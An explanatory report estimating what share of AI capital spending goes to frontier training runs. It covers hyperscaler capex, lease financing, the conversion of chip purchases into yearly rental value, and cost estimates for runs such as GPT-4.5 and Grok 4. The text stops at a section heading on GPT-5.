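# Frontier training runs as a share of AI capital spending

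## The quantities being compared and why the share matters

Frontier AI models are the most capable models of their day, and a handful of companies train them in data centres on very large numbers of specialised chips. The research firm Gartner expects AI companies to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026, according to ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026). Only part of this spending goes to training ever larger models. The same kinds of chip are also used to answer chatbot questions, pick adverts, rank social media posts and run cloud customers' software, and companies rarely publish how their spending is divided among these uses.

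If AI spending fell sharply, companies might shrink their largest training runs, or they might keep the runs going by cutting something else. Which they could do depends partly on how much of the spending goes to training and partly on who owns the chips.

### Who buys the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle are called *hyperscalers* because they build and run data centres on the largest scale. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Compute* means the use of AI chips, and it can be measured in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or dollars. The *installed base* is all the AI chips in operation at a given time. *Capital spending*, or capex, is what a company spends in a year on long-lived assets such as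 chips, servers, buildings and power equipment.

Smaller firms that specialise in AI computing also buy chips and rent them out. CoreWeave had more than 1.7 gigawatts of capacity running at the end of September 2026 and counts OpenAI among its customers (CoreWeave, 2026). It pays for its growth partly with customers' prepayments and partly with loans backed by their contracts.

The question centres on the *frontier labs*, which develop the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Most of them own few chips or none. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The labs inside Google and Meta use whatever share of the fleet their parent companies allot them. SpaceXAI has its own data centres and rents some of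 that capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how one large rental works. Anthropic promised to lease more than a gigawatt's worth of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, for five years. Backed by that promise, a company that exists only for this deal borrows from investors, who have committed $34.5 billion. It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the interest and the debt. The chipmaker Broadcom, which benefits when more TPUs go into service, has agreed to absorb much of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. The buildings are financed in a similar way. Project companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres, the cloud firm Fluidstack rents the finished space, and Anthropic rents it from Fluidstack. Anthropic therefore doesn't need the purchase price up front.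 Because the new company owns the racks, a tally of AI capital spending that includes only the hyperscalers will miss them.

Many of the contracts are *take-or-pay commitments*, which oblige the tenant to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 and Amazon $110 billion through 2036 on such terms, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Amazon and Google are also shareholders in Anthropic, having invested about $18 billion and $23 billion respectively, and critics have called such arrangements circular. The pattern may be changing, since Anthropic told prospective investors that it is moving from a cloud-only model towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. It would still rent most of its chips.

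Capital spending and a lab's compute bill include the cost of the same chips at different times. The owner pays for a chip once, when buying it, and the lab pays to use it over the following years. The lab's price has to cover electricity and interest, and is meant to leave the owner a profit.

### What the chips do

*Training* is the process by which a model learns from examples. The model makes a guess, and when the guess is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's *weights*, the strengths of its internal connections, so that later guesses are better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a longer account. A language model guesses the next piece of text. After training on enough recipes, for example, it learns that "melt the butter in a" is often followed by "pan". *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text.

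A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. If someone types "What can I cook with two eggs and some rice?", it may well add a second question, as if the text were a page of forum posts. *Post-training* teaches it to reply with a recipe. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a scoring system rewards the better attempts.

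*Experiments* come before all this. A lab might train two small models, one with extra cookery books in its data and one without, to find out whether the books help before it uses them in a full-sized run.

*Inference* means running a model that has already learned. Chips in a data centre do this when a chatbot answers a user's question. Labs also run inference for their own staff. Reinforcement learning, a form of training, needs a lot of inference because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored, so training and inference partly overlap.

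Two larger categories build on these. A *final training run* is the run that produces a released model, including both pretraining and post-training. *Research compute* is everything a lab uses to develop models: final runs, experiments, models it trains but never releases, and synthetic data, which existing models generate to train new ones. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* makes the same distinction, and warns that people who quote "the cost of training a model" often mean only the final run. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides compute differently, into serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Research compute includes both kinds of research.

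The share also depends on whether it is measured in dollars or operations, even for the same lab in the same year. *Utilisation* is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a piece of work achieves. Experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final runs because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug and chips sit idle in between. A dollar spent on experiments therefore usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run.

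### The argument about revenue

The case against the spending boom is that AI earns too little to pay for it. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports Gartner's estimate that data centres need to bring in a cumulative $8.5 trillion through 2030 but will get no more than $3.6 trillion. The $8.5 trillion includes financing costs and a 12% return on capital, according to ITPro, so it is more than owners need to get their money back. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Is AI Worth The Cost?* (2026), estimates that it would take at least $3 trillion just to break even on hyperscaler spending up to 2027. The two estimates cover different years and costs, but both support the case against the boom.

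History gives the critics some support. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, compares the boom with the building of railways, highways, telecoms and electric grids, and finds that AI takes a larger share of GDP than any of them did. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) says the railway and telecom booms ruined investors even though the technology was sound, because demand arrived later than the builders had assumed.

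However, revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and it told investors that customers wanted more than its chips could supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). This is strong evidence of demand for one lab's products, but weaker evidence that the whole build-out will be profitable, since Gartner expects firms that own significant AI infrastructure to collect less than half of AI revenue.

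Many people conclude that if the critics are right and spending has to fall, the growth of frontier training must slow as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that companies will cut back sharply on scaling if their investments fail to earn enough. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly says that frontier compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue rises fast enough to justify the expense. Both warnings are reasonable, but the conclusion that training will fall if total spending falls rests on the usually unstated premise that training depends on the total.

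The share of compute used by final training runs limits how much of a cut other uses can absorb. Suppose AI companies run 100 units of compute, and a pullback (a sustained fall in capital spending across the industry, or a halt in its growth) removes 30. If final training runs use 80 units, other uses can lose at most 20, so training must lose at least 10. If final runs use 5, the whole cut could in principle fall on other uses.

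A small share shows that there is room in principle to protect training, but whether a given lab can do so depends on what the other compute is doing and who controls it. A chip that ranks Instagram posts for Meta is no help to OpenAI unless Meta rents it out. Labs also need compute for inference, which brings in the money to rent chips, and for experiments, which are how they learn which large runs are worth doing.

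The example also overstates the effect of a pullback in one respect, because companies can add fewer chips without removing any they already have. If the installed base is 100 units and annual purchases fall from 50 to 25, the base still grows by a quarter over the next year, ignoring retired chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes this point about flat capital spending, which can keep increasing the stock of compute for years.

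A use of compute that starts small can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share of it. In an Epoch AI illustration, the leading labs quadruple their compute every year while the world's compute triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years. As their share nears 100%, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as total production. The share therefore also gives a rough idea of how long frontier training could keep growing after the industry around it had slowed.

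### Four meanings of "the training share"

People use the phrase for at least four different quantities, from narrow to broad:

- **The single largest run.** The compute that goes into one model, the biggest of its year. This is what most people picture, and what matters most for how capable the best model can be.
- **All final training runs.** Every run that ends in a released model, including the smaller and cheaper versions that labs sell alongside their flagships.
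- **All research compute.** Final runs plus the experiments, synthetic data and abandoned models around them.
- **Everything a lab uses.** Research compute plus inference for customers and staff. Calling this "training" is simply a mistake, but it happens whenever someone treats a lab's whole data centre contract as the cost of its next model.

Each of these can be divided by any of three denominators. A lab's compute bill suits questions about what the lab itself could reallocate. Anthropic's came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The world's installed base of computing suits questions about physical capacity, such as how much of it a given run occupies. Annual capital spending is the figure in the headlines, but it is the hardest of the three to use because it counts a year's purchases of things that will last for several years,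 including buildings and power equipment.

That makes twelve ratios, which can differ greatly and all be correct. Tom's Hardware's headline about Anthropic gives research compute as a share of one lab's bill. Epoch AI's title about final runs being a minority gives final runs as a share of research compute, which is a thirteenth ratio. A reader who remembers only "most of it goes on training" and "training is a small part of it" will think one of them must be wrong.

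The share also depends on the period over which it is measured. If the largest run occupies a quarter of a lab's chips for three months, it uses a quarter of the lab's compute during those months and a sixteenth for the year. The yearly figure is the right one to compare with annual spending, while the one-quarter share is the right one for judging whether a lab can assemble enough chips in one place to do the run at all.

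### The formula

For judging a pullback across the industry, the most useful of these ratios is the part of the world's compute that goes to final training runs. Nobody measures it directly. It breaks into three pieces, each of which somebody has at least tried to measure:

**share of world compute going to final runs = labs' share of world compute × research share of lab compute × final-run share of research compute**

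If W is the compute the world uses in a year, L the part the frontier labs use, R the labs' research compute and F the compute for their final runs, then L/W × R/L × F/R = F/W, because L and R cancel. They cancel only if each covers the same labs, over the same year and in the same unit, both times it appears. In practice, the available figures come from different years and different companies, and some are in chips while others are in dollars.

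**The labs' share of world compute** is uncertain because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between their frontier labs and the rest of the business. The share also depends on whether compute counts as OpenAI's when Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for its own customers on chips that OpenAI cannot redirect to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) leaves this question partly open. The world total is also an estimate, because some chips that manufacturers have sold are not yet installed in data centres.

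The research share of lab compute is uncertain because labs move the same chips between research and serving customers, and disclose little about how they account for this. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not reveal how it decides the split. The R&D line in Anthropic's accounts also includes the company's own everyday use of Claude, some of which has little to do with developing models.

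**The final-run share of research compute** is the least well measured of the three. Epoch AI has figures for only three companies, and just one of them, OpenAI, is a frontier lab. The final-run figures also rely partly on outsiders' estimates of how much compute each released model took to train and the hourly cost of the chips.

Errors in the factors multiply. If the true value of each factor could be 1.5 times the best guess, the true product could be more than three times the estimate. The formula is therefore better for telling whether the share is closer to 1% or 30% than for estimating it to the nearest percentage point. Multiplying the result by the largest run's portion of all final runs gives the share for that single run. Comparing any of these quantities with capital spending requires first converting chip time into dollars.

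## Putting capital spending and training costs in the same units

Labs mostly rent chips that other companies have bought, so comparing a training run's cost with capital spending means working out what a data centre costs per year. That depends on its purchase price and how long its chips last.

### How much the companies are spending

In October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta updated their spending plans for 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the total at $720–740 billion, which agrees with the companies' own statements. Meta (2026) gives a range of $135–145 billion in its quarterly results, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects about $170 billion for the calendar year, according to ANI's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026). Amazon repeated its forecast of about $220 billion, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial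 report card* (2026), and Alphabet kept its range of $195–205 billion.

| Capital spending, $ billion | 2025 | 2026, January forecast | 2026, October forecast | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 128 | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | about 90 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | about 110 | 140 or more | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | about 400 | 640 or more | 720–740 | 210 |

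Amazon's 2025 figure comes from Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, and the other three come from Epoch AI. Fitzgerald notes that the $210 billion the four companies spent in the latest quarter equals 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which makes the 2024 total about $250 billion. Spending has therefore nearly tripled in two years. Alphabet's has almost quadrupled from $52.5 billion in 2024, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). The 2026 forecasts look achievable, since the four had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September and another quarter like the last one would bring them into the range.

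Amazon and Alphabet have both said that they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion. Other forecasts cover different groups of companies:

- Moody's, a credit-rating agency, expects more than $1 trillion from the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave, up from more than $800 billion in 2026, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*.
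- S&P Global Ratings expects investment to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027 and includes SpaceX in its group, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*.
- TrendForce, a market researcher, expects more than $1.5 trillion from nine firms, four of them Chinese, up from $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.
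- Morgan Stanley expects $1.66 trillion from large and specialist cloud companies, not counting rented sites, according to *2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent* (2026).

The choice of companies explains only part of the spread in forecasts. Moody's figures imply growth of about 25%, while TrendForce expects 60%. JPMorgan expects AI capital spending to almost double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). Leveling off would be a pullback, even with spending at a record.

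Some of the increase buys no extra computing, because memory chips have become much more expensive. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said memory prices were the main reason the company raised its 2026 forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to Boston 25 News. TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that memory would account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and it expected their total capital spending to rise by half between those years. On those figures, for every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $53 goes to things other than memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, with only $48 going to things other than memory.

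The 68% is probably too high. Alphabet says that data centres took about 35% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, which left about 65% for servers and networking equipment, including their memory. Still, the companies' explanations support the direction of TrendForce's estimate, so growth in capital spending overstates growth in computing.

### What the totals include and leave out

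The totals cover more than AI. Amazon's total includes robots, satellites and a large amount of retail infrastructure such as warehouses. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for about 65% of its third-quarter spending ($51.1 billion of $78.7 billion), and AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases. But Amazon (2026) attributes the recent $94.8 billion rise in its yearly purchases of property and equipment primarily to AI.

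Even AI spending goes partly to things other than chips. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet planned to put about 60% of its 2026 spending into servers and the other 40% into networking and data centres, which include the buildings and their power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's products made up about 30% of 2024 capital spending at each of Microsoft and Meta, which relied mainly on Nvidia for AI computing. That share has probably grown since, but a large part of total capital spending still goes to things other than AI chips.

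The four-company total also excludes several big buyers. Oracle expects to spend $90–95 billion in its financial year to May 2027, up from $55.7 billion the year before, according to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. For 2026, *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) lists $85.6 billion for SpaceX, which also builds rockets and satellites, $38 billion for CoreWeave and $27 billion for Nebius, both specialist AI clouds. Together these four companies add about $240 billion, a third of what the big four spend.

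Chinese firms are missing too. TrendForce's $957 billion forecast for 2026 covers the big four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Subtracting the American companies' own forecasts leaves about $135 billion for the four Chinese companies, whose spending TrendForce expects to grow by more than 80% this year.

Leases are harder to classify. The five hyperscalers have signed about $1 trillion of data centre leases that have not yet begun, according to Moody's. Meta, for example, has committed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will start renting them in 2028 and 2029. The other 80%, about $33 billion, is someone else's capital spending. The companies also define capital spending differently. Meta includes its repayments on *finance leases*, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft's headline capital spending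 for the third quarter was $45.2 billion, but its cash spending was $39.4 billion, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Microsoft (Q1 Results)*. A total that mixes these definitions is accurate to perhaps the nearest 10%, which is enough to estimate the training share.

### Why a run's cost can't simply be divided by capital spending

OpenAI trained its model GPT-4.5 in 2024. The final run cost about $0.4 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimates of the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly rent. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was about $250 billion that year. The run's cost was 0.16% of that total, which makes it look trivial.

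The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $0.4 billion paid for a few months' use of chips, while the $250 billion paid for equipment that would work for years. Suppose a lab buys 100 chips for $5 million and they last five years. Ignoring interest and electricity, a year's use of them costs $1 million, so a run that occupies all 100 for three months costs $250,000. The run's cost equals 5% of the year's capital spending, even though it used 25% of the year's computing.

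The simple fraction is right when purchases are steady. If the lab had bought 100 chips every year for five years, it would own 500, and the same run would take 5% of its computing, matching the simple fraction. The two percentages differ when purchases are growing fast, because most of the chips are then new and the fleet is small compared with the latest year's purchases. The big four are in that position now, since they will have spent about $1.4 trillion from 2024 to 2026, less than twice what they are spending in 2026 alone.

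### What a gigawatt costs for a year

The size of an AI data centre is usually given as the electrical power it can use, in gigawatts. Epoch AI has modelled a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, all of it Nvidia GB200 servers. It costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

Most of the operating cost is electricity. The model assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. That comes to about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, at a cost of about $0.6 billion.

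To turn the $38 billion into a yearly cost, Epoch AI multiplies it by a *capital recovery factor*. This works like a mortgage payment. It is the fraction of the price that the owner must earn back every year, in equal amounts, to have recovered the money with a return by the time the asset wears out. If *r* is the yearly return that investors require and *n* is the asset's working life in years, then

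**recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the rest of the facility. If investors require between 7% and 10%, those factors correspond to a life of five to six years for the computing equipment and roughly 11 to 15 years for the building and its power equipment. Together with the model's total of $8.5 billion a year, they also imply that about $24 billion of the purchase price goes on computing equipment and about $14 billion on the facility:

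- **Computing equipment:** $24 billion × 0.24 = $5.8 billion a year
- **Facility:** $14 billion × 0.13 = $1.8 billion a year
- **Operation:** $0.9 billion a year
- **Total:** $8.5 billion a year

The life of the chips matters most, because they are the most expensive part and wear out or fall behind soonest. Epoch AI gives the yearly cost for a shorter and a longer life as well:

| Working life of computing equipment | One gigawatt for a year | A three-month run using the whole site |
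|---|---|---|
| 3 years | about $13 billion | about $3.3 billion |
| 5–6 years (main estimate) | $8.5 billion | about $2.1 billion |
| 7 years | about $7 billion | about $1.8 billion |

The calculated cost of identical runs on identical chips can differ by almost a factor of two, depending only on the useful life assumed for the chips in accounting. Alphabet assumes six years for its servers and networking equipment. A working chip may stop being worth its electricity sooner than that if newer ones do the same work much more cheaply. But when computing power is scarce, owners have reason to keep old chips running.

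The $38 billion is itself uncertain. In its survey of actual sites, Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing equipment. With the same recovery factors and operating cost, the $44 billion comes to about $10 billion a year. The survey's figure per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling and other overheads, is closer to $30 billion, so two news stories about "a one-gigawatt data centre" may describe sites of rather different size and cost. Both estimates also depend on the price of memory, so either could soon be out of date.

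A lab that rents pays more than the owner's cost. A gigawatt rents for about $10–15 billion a year with a long-term commitment. After operating costs, that rent would repay the $38 billion in roughly three to four years. Part of the margin compensates the landlord for the risk that the chips lose their value early. If they last only three years, the owner's cost is $13 billion a year, and a landlord charging $10 billion loses money.

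If the big four spent all of this year's roughly $730 billion in capital spending on data centres like the one in Epoch AI's model, they would get about 19 gigawatts of capacity. That capacity would cost about $160 billion a year to own and run, or $190–290 billion a year to rent. Both figures overstate the AI capacity the four are adding, because the $730 billion also covers Amazon's warehouses and many ordinary servers, but they are in the same units as the cost of a training run.

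They also allow a better comparison for GPT-4.5. Its $0.4 billion training cost is a rent, so it should be compared with another rent. If the ratio of rents to building costs was the same in 2024 as it is now, the equipment that the four companies bought for $250 billion would have rented for about $65–100 billion a year. GPT-4.5's training would then be equivalent to 0.4–0.6% of the year's new capacity, rather than 0.16%. During the roughly four months of the run, it occupied the equivalent of 1.2–1.8% of that capacity, or about $3–4.5 billion worth of data centre.

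The corrected figures are still rough. Including older equipment still in service would lower them, and excluding everything unrelated to AI would raise them, possibly by a lot. But for a lab that wants to repeat such a run during a pullback, the few billion dollars' worth of data centre is more informative than the 0.16%, because the lab must obtain all that equipment at once.

### Counting the same chips twice

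Adding the labs' compute bills to the hyperscalers' capital spending overstates the size of the AI industry. The hyperscalers recover their capital spending through the rent the labs pay, so the sum counts the same chips twice. These bills are large, with Anthropic's alone running at close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

If a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and a lab rents it for $12 billion a year, the lab pays $60 billion over five years. Adding the two gives $98 billion, but this counts the construction cost twice. The rent already covers the $38 billion of construction and about $4.5 billion of operating costs, and the remaining $17.5 billion goes to the landlord's lenders and shareholders.

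The overlap is spreading as companies rent from one another. Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI and Meta, and Amazon says both customers have also signed new agreements with AWS. Meta is therefore both a large builder and a customer of other large builders. Adding up its capital spending, its cloud bills and its providers' capital spending will count some chips two or even three times.

Companies' capital spending figures can also overlap. Microsoft spent less than it had forecast in the third quarter because other companies delivered computing capacity late, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. This implies that Microsoft's capital spending includes some capacity that other firms build for it. If one of those firms is a specialist cloud that reports the same equipment as its own capital spending, adding their totals counts it twice.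 Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius therefore add at most $240 billion to the big four's total, and probably less.

Counting either capital spending or rent, but not both, avoids these problems. Capital spending alone shows how much the industry is building. The sensible measure of a training run's share is its rental value divided by the rental value of all the capacity in use, whoever owns it.

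### The delay between buying and using

Companies pay for much of a data centre before it starts operating. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Construction spending comes earliest because the building has to be in place before the servers, which can arrive close to the opening date. Part of 2026's capital spending is therefore for computing that labs will first use in 2027 or 2028.

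A chip can also sit idle if its building or power supply is late. Key4biz reports that connecting a new site to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European centres. Moody's expects power constraints and chip shortages to delay construction of American data centres. There seems to be no good public measure of how long chips wait between sale and first use, so any estimate of the training share has to assume a length for that delay.

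The assumption matters because spending is growing fast. The four companies' total rose by about 80%, from $400 billion in 2025 to $730 billion in 2026. If the equipment in use in 2026 were what they paid for in 2025, the right starting total would be $400 billion, and using $730 billion would make every training run's share of spending look little more than half its true size. With a six-month delay, the shares would look about a quarter too small.

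For example, Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. The chips it used must have been bought and installed by then, while the $250 billion includes everything the four companies bought up to the end of December.

The delay also applies when spending falls. Sites that companies have already paid for keep opening for a year or more after new orders drop, so the labs' supply of computing can keep growing for a while even as capital spending shrinks.

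## Estimating the cost of one large training run

The $0.4 billion cost of GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, like nearly every published cost of a frontier training run. An estimator can work out how many arithmetic operations the run took and how long chips would need to perform them, or find out how many chips the lab used and for how many days. Both methods give chip-hours, which the estimator multiplies by an hourly rent.

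### From operations to dollars

Epoch AI uses this formula:

**cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

The part in brackets is the number of operations that one chip gets through in an hour, because peak speed is per second and an hour has 3,600 seconds. The inputs are:

- **Operations:** all the additions and multiplications in the run. A common rule of thumb is six operations for every weight in the model and every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.
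- **Peak speed:** the most operations a chip can do in a second. For an Nvidia H100 this is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers. Chips run faster with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise.
- **Utilisation:** Epoch AI assumes 15–35% of peak speed for pretraining.
- **Price:** $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour.

The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so Epoch AI thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true value of an input lies outside its range. It chose the utilisation range of 15–35% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, assuming they trained on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but worse memory and slower connections between chips. A frontier lab with better hardware should therefore achieve somewhat higher utilisation.

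Reinforcement learning has lower utilisation because the model spends much of the time generating attempts one token at a time, while the chip's arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives from memory. How much lower is unclear, since Epoch AI's article has 5–20% in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations of reinforcement learning would cost $1.1 billion at 5% utilisation and $5.6 billion at 1%. A lab with a bill that large would have a strong reason to make the process more efficient, so 5–20% seems the better guess for frontier labs.

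### A run the size of Grok 4

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. With H100s, 25% utilisation and a rent of $2 an hour, the calculation goes as follows:

1. One chip performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600 = 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour.
2. The run needs 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 8.9 × 10¹⁷ = 562 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips for about 234 days.
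3. At $2 an hour, that costs $1.12 billion.

Changing the utilisation and the price within Epoch AI's ranges gives a wide spread:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 25% | 562 million | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 35% | 401 million | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |

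The costs in the corners of the table are less likely than those in the middle, because utilisation and price would both have to be extreme. If the two vary independently, about 80% of the possible costs lie between $0.75 billion and $2.25 billion.

Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4 is only $490 million. It started from what was known about the resources used for the previous model, Grok 3, assumed how much xAI had scaled up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours, less than half the number in the worked example. For 246 million hours to produce 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the chips would have had to average 57% of their peak speed, well above the range for pretraining. If the run included a lot of reinforcement learning, 57% is even less plausible. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers could explain part of the gap, but one of the two estimates could also be wrong. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements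 about the run as "often vague".

Epoch AI checked the $490 million estimate by adding the chips' loss in value during the run to the cost of electricity, and got the same answer. This is good evidence that $2 an hour was a fair price. It is only weak evidence for the number of hours, because both calculations use the same figure of 246 million. A reasonable cost range for a run like Grok 4's is perhaps $0.5–1.2 billion.

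### Counting chips and days

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the data centre than about the number of operations, so it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the rent:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The number of chips is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The central estimates are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of $0.39 billion. Each central estimate is the geometric mean of its range, which suits quantities that could be off by a factor of two in either direction. The cost is $0.13 billion with every input at its low end and $1.2 billion with every input at its high end.

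This method doesn't need a figure for utilisation, which is its main advantage. A lab pays for a chip whether it is in use or idle, so the estimate already includes the cost of idle time. The method's weakness is that outsiders can see a building but not how its chips are used. If OpenAI used a third of the site for something else during those months, the estimate is too high.

When there is no evidence about the operations or the chips, Epoch AI guesses the operations from how well the model does on tests. It finds how scores rise with compute among models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. In a trial on models with known compute, the guesses were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For GPT-4.5 this method gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost only about $0.14 billion at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The chip count, which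 is better evidence, implies about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations at the same utilisation, two and a half times as many. Epoch AI doesn't use test scores for reasoning models, which do better when they spend more compute on each answer, so the method is of little use for the newest models.

The operations formula can be checked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said cost "a few $10M's" to train. Epoch AI estimates from the model's test scores that training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. For that many operations, the formula gives a cost of $43 million with the most favourable utilisation and price, $81 million with the middle values used above, and $200 million with the least favourable. Amodei's figure is at the low end. Either Anthropic used its chips more efficiently than Epoch AI's range allows for, or training took fewer operations than Epoch AI estimates.

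### Where a run begins and ends

The estimates are for the final run alone, and in practice it is hard to say what belongs to it.

Reinforcement learning accounts for a larger share of the cost than of the operations. If a fifth of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest were pretraining at 25%, the run would need 730 million chip-hours instead of 562 million, and reinforcement learning would account for 38% of the total. Most of the reinforcement learning time would go on inference, so an estimate that counted only the chips adjusting the model's weights would miss much of the cost.

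Other models may also work on the run, and they need chips too. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first OpenAI model trained with significant supervision from other models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that much of the compute goes into safety and alignment. That work presumably includes both training and testing, but Brockman did not separate them.

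Synthetic data raises a similar problem. If a lab spends $400 million training a large model, then uses it to write the training data for a small model that costs $50 million, the small model's total cost could be $50 million or $450 million, depending on whether the large model's training counts. Epoch AI raises this question in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) but leaves it open. Adding the $400 million to the cost of every small model trained on the large model's data would count it many times.

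Labs also build several releases on one pretrained model, called a *base model*. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Epoch AI counts a base model once, even if the lab releases both the base and a later version. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for o1 and OpenAI's other early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the base model. A new release can therefore cost very little if the lab already has the base.

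Some large training runs never lead to a release. While Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth, Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $120 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The usual definition counts this as a final run only if Meta releases the model, and otherwise as research spending, even though the computation is the same. Final-run estimates therefore understate what labs spend on very large runs. The size of the gap is unknown because labs seldom announce their failures.

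When a lab plans under a tight budget, the costs it should count depend on what it already has. If it has a good base model and plenty of synthetic data, it can make another release for the cost of post-training, but it has to pay all the costs to start a new generation.

### Why GPT-5's final run shrank

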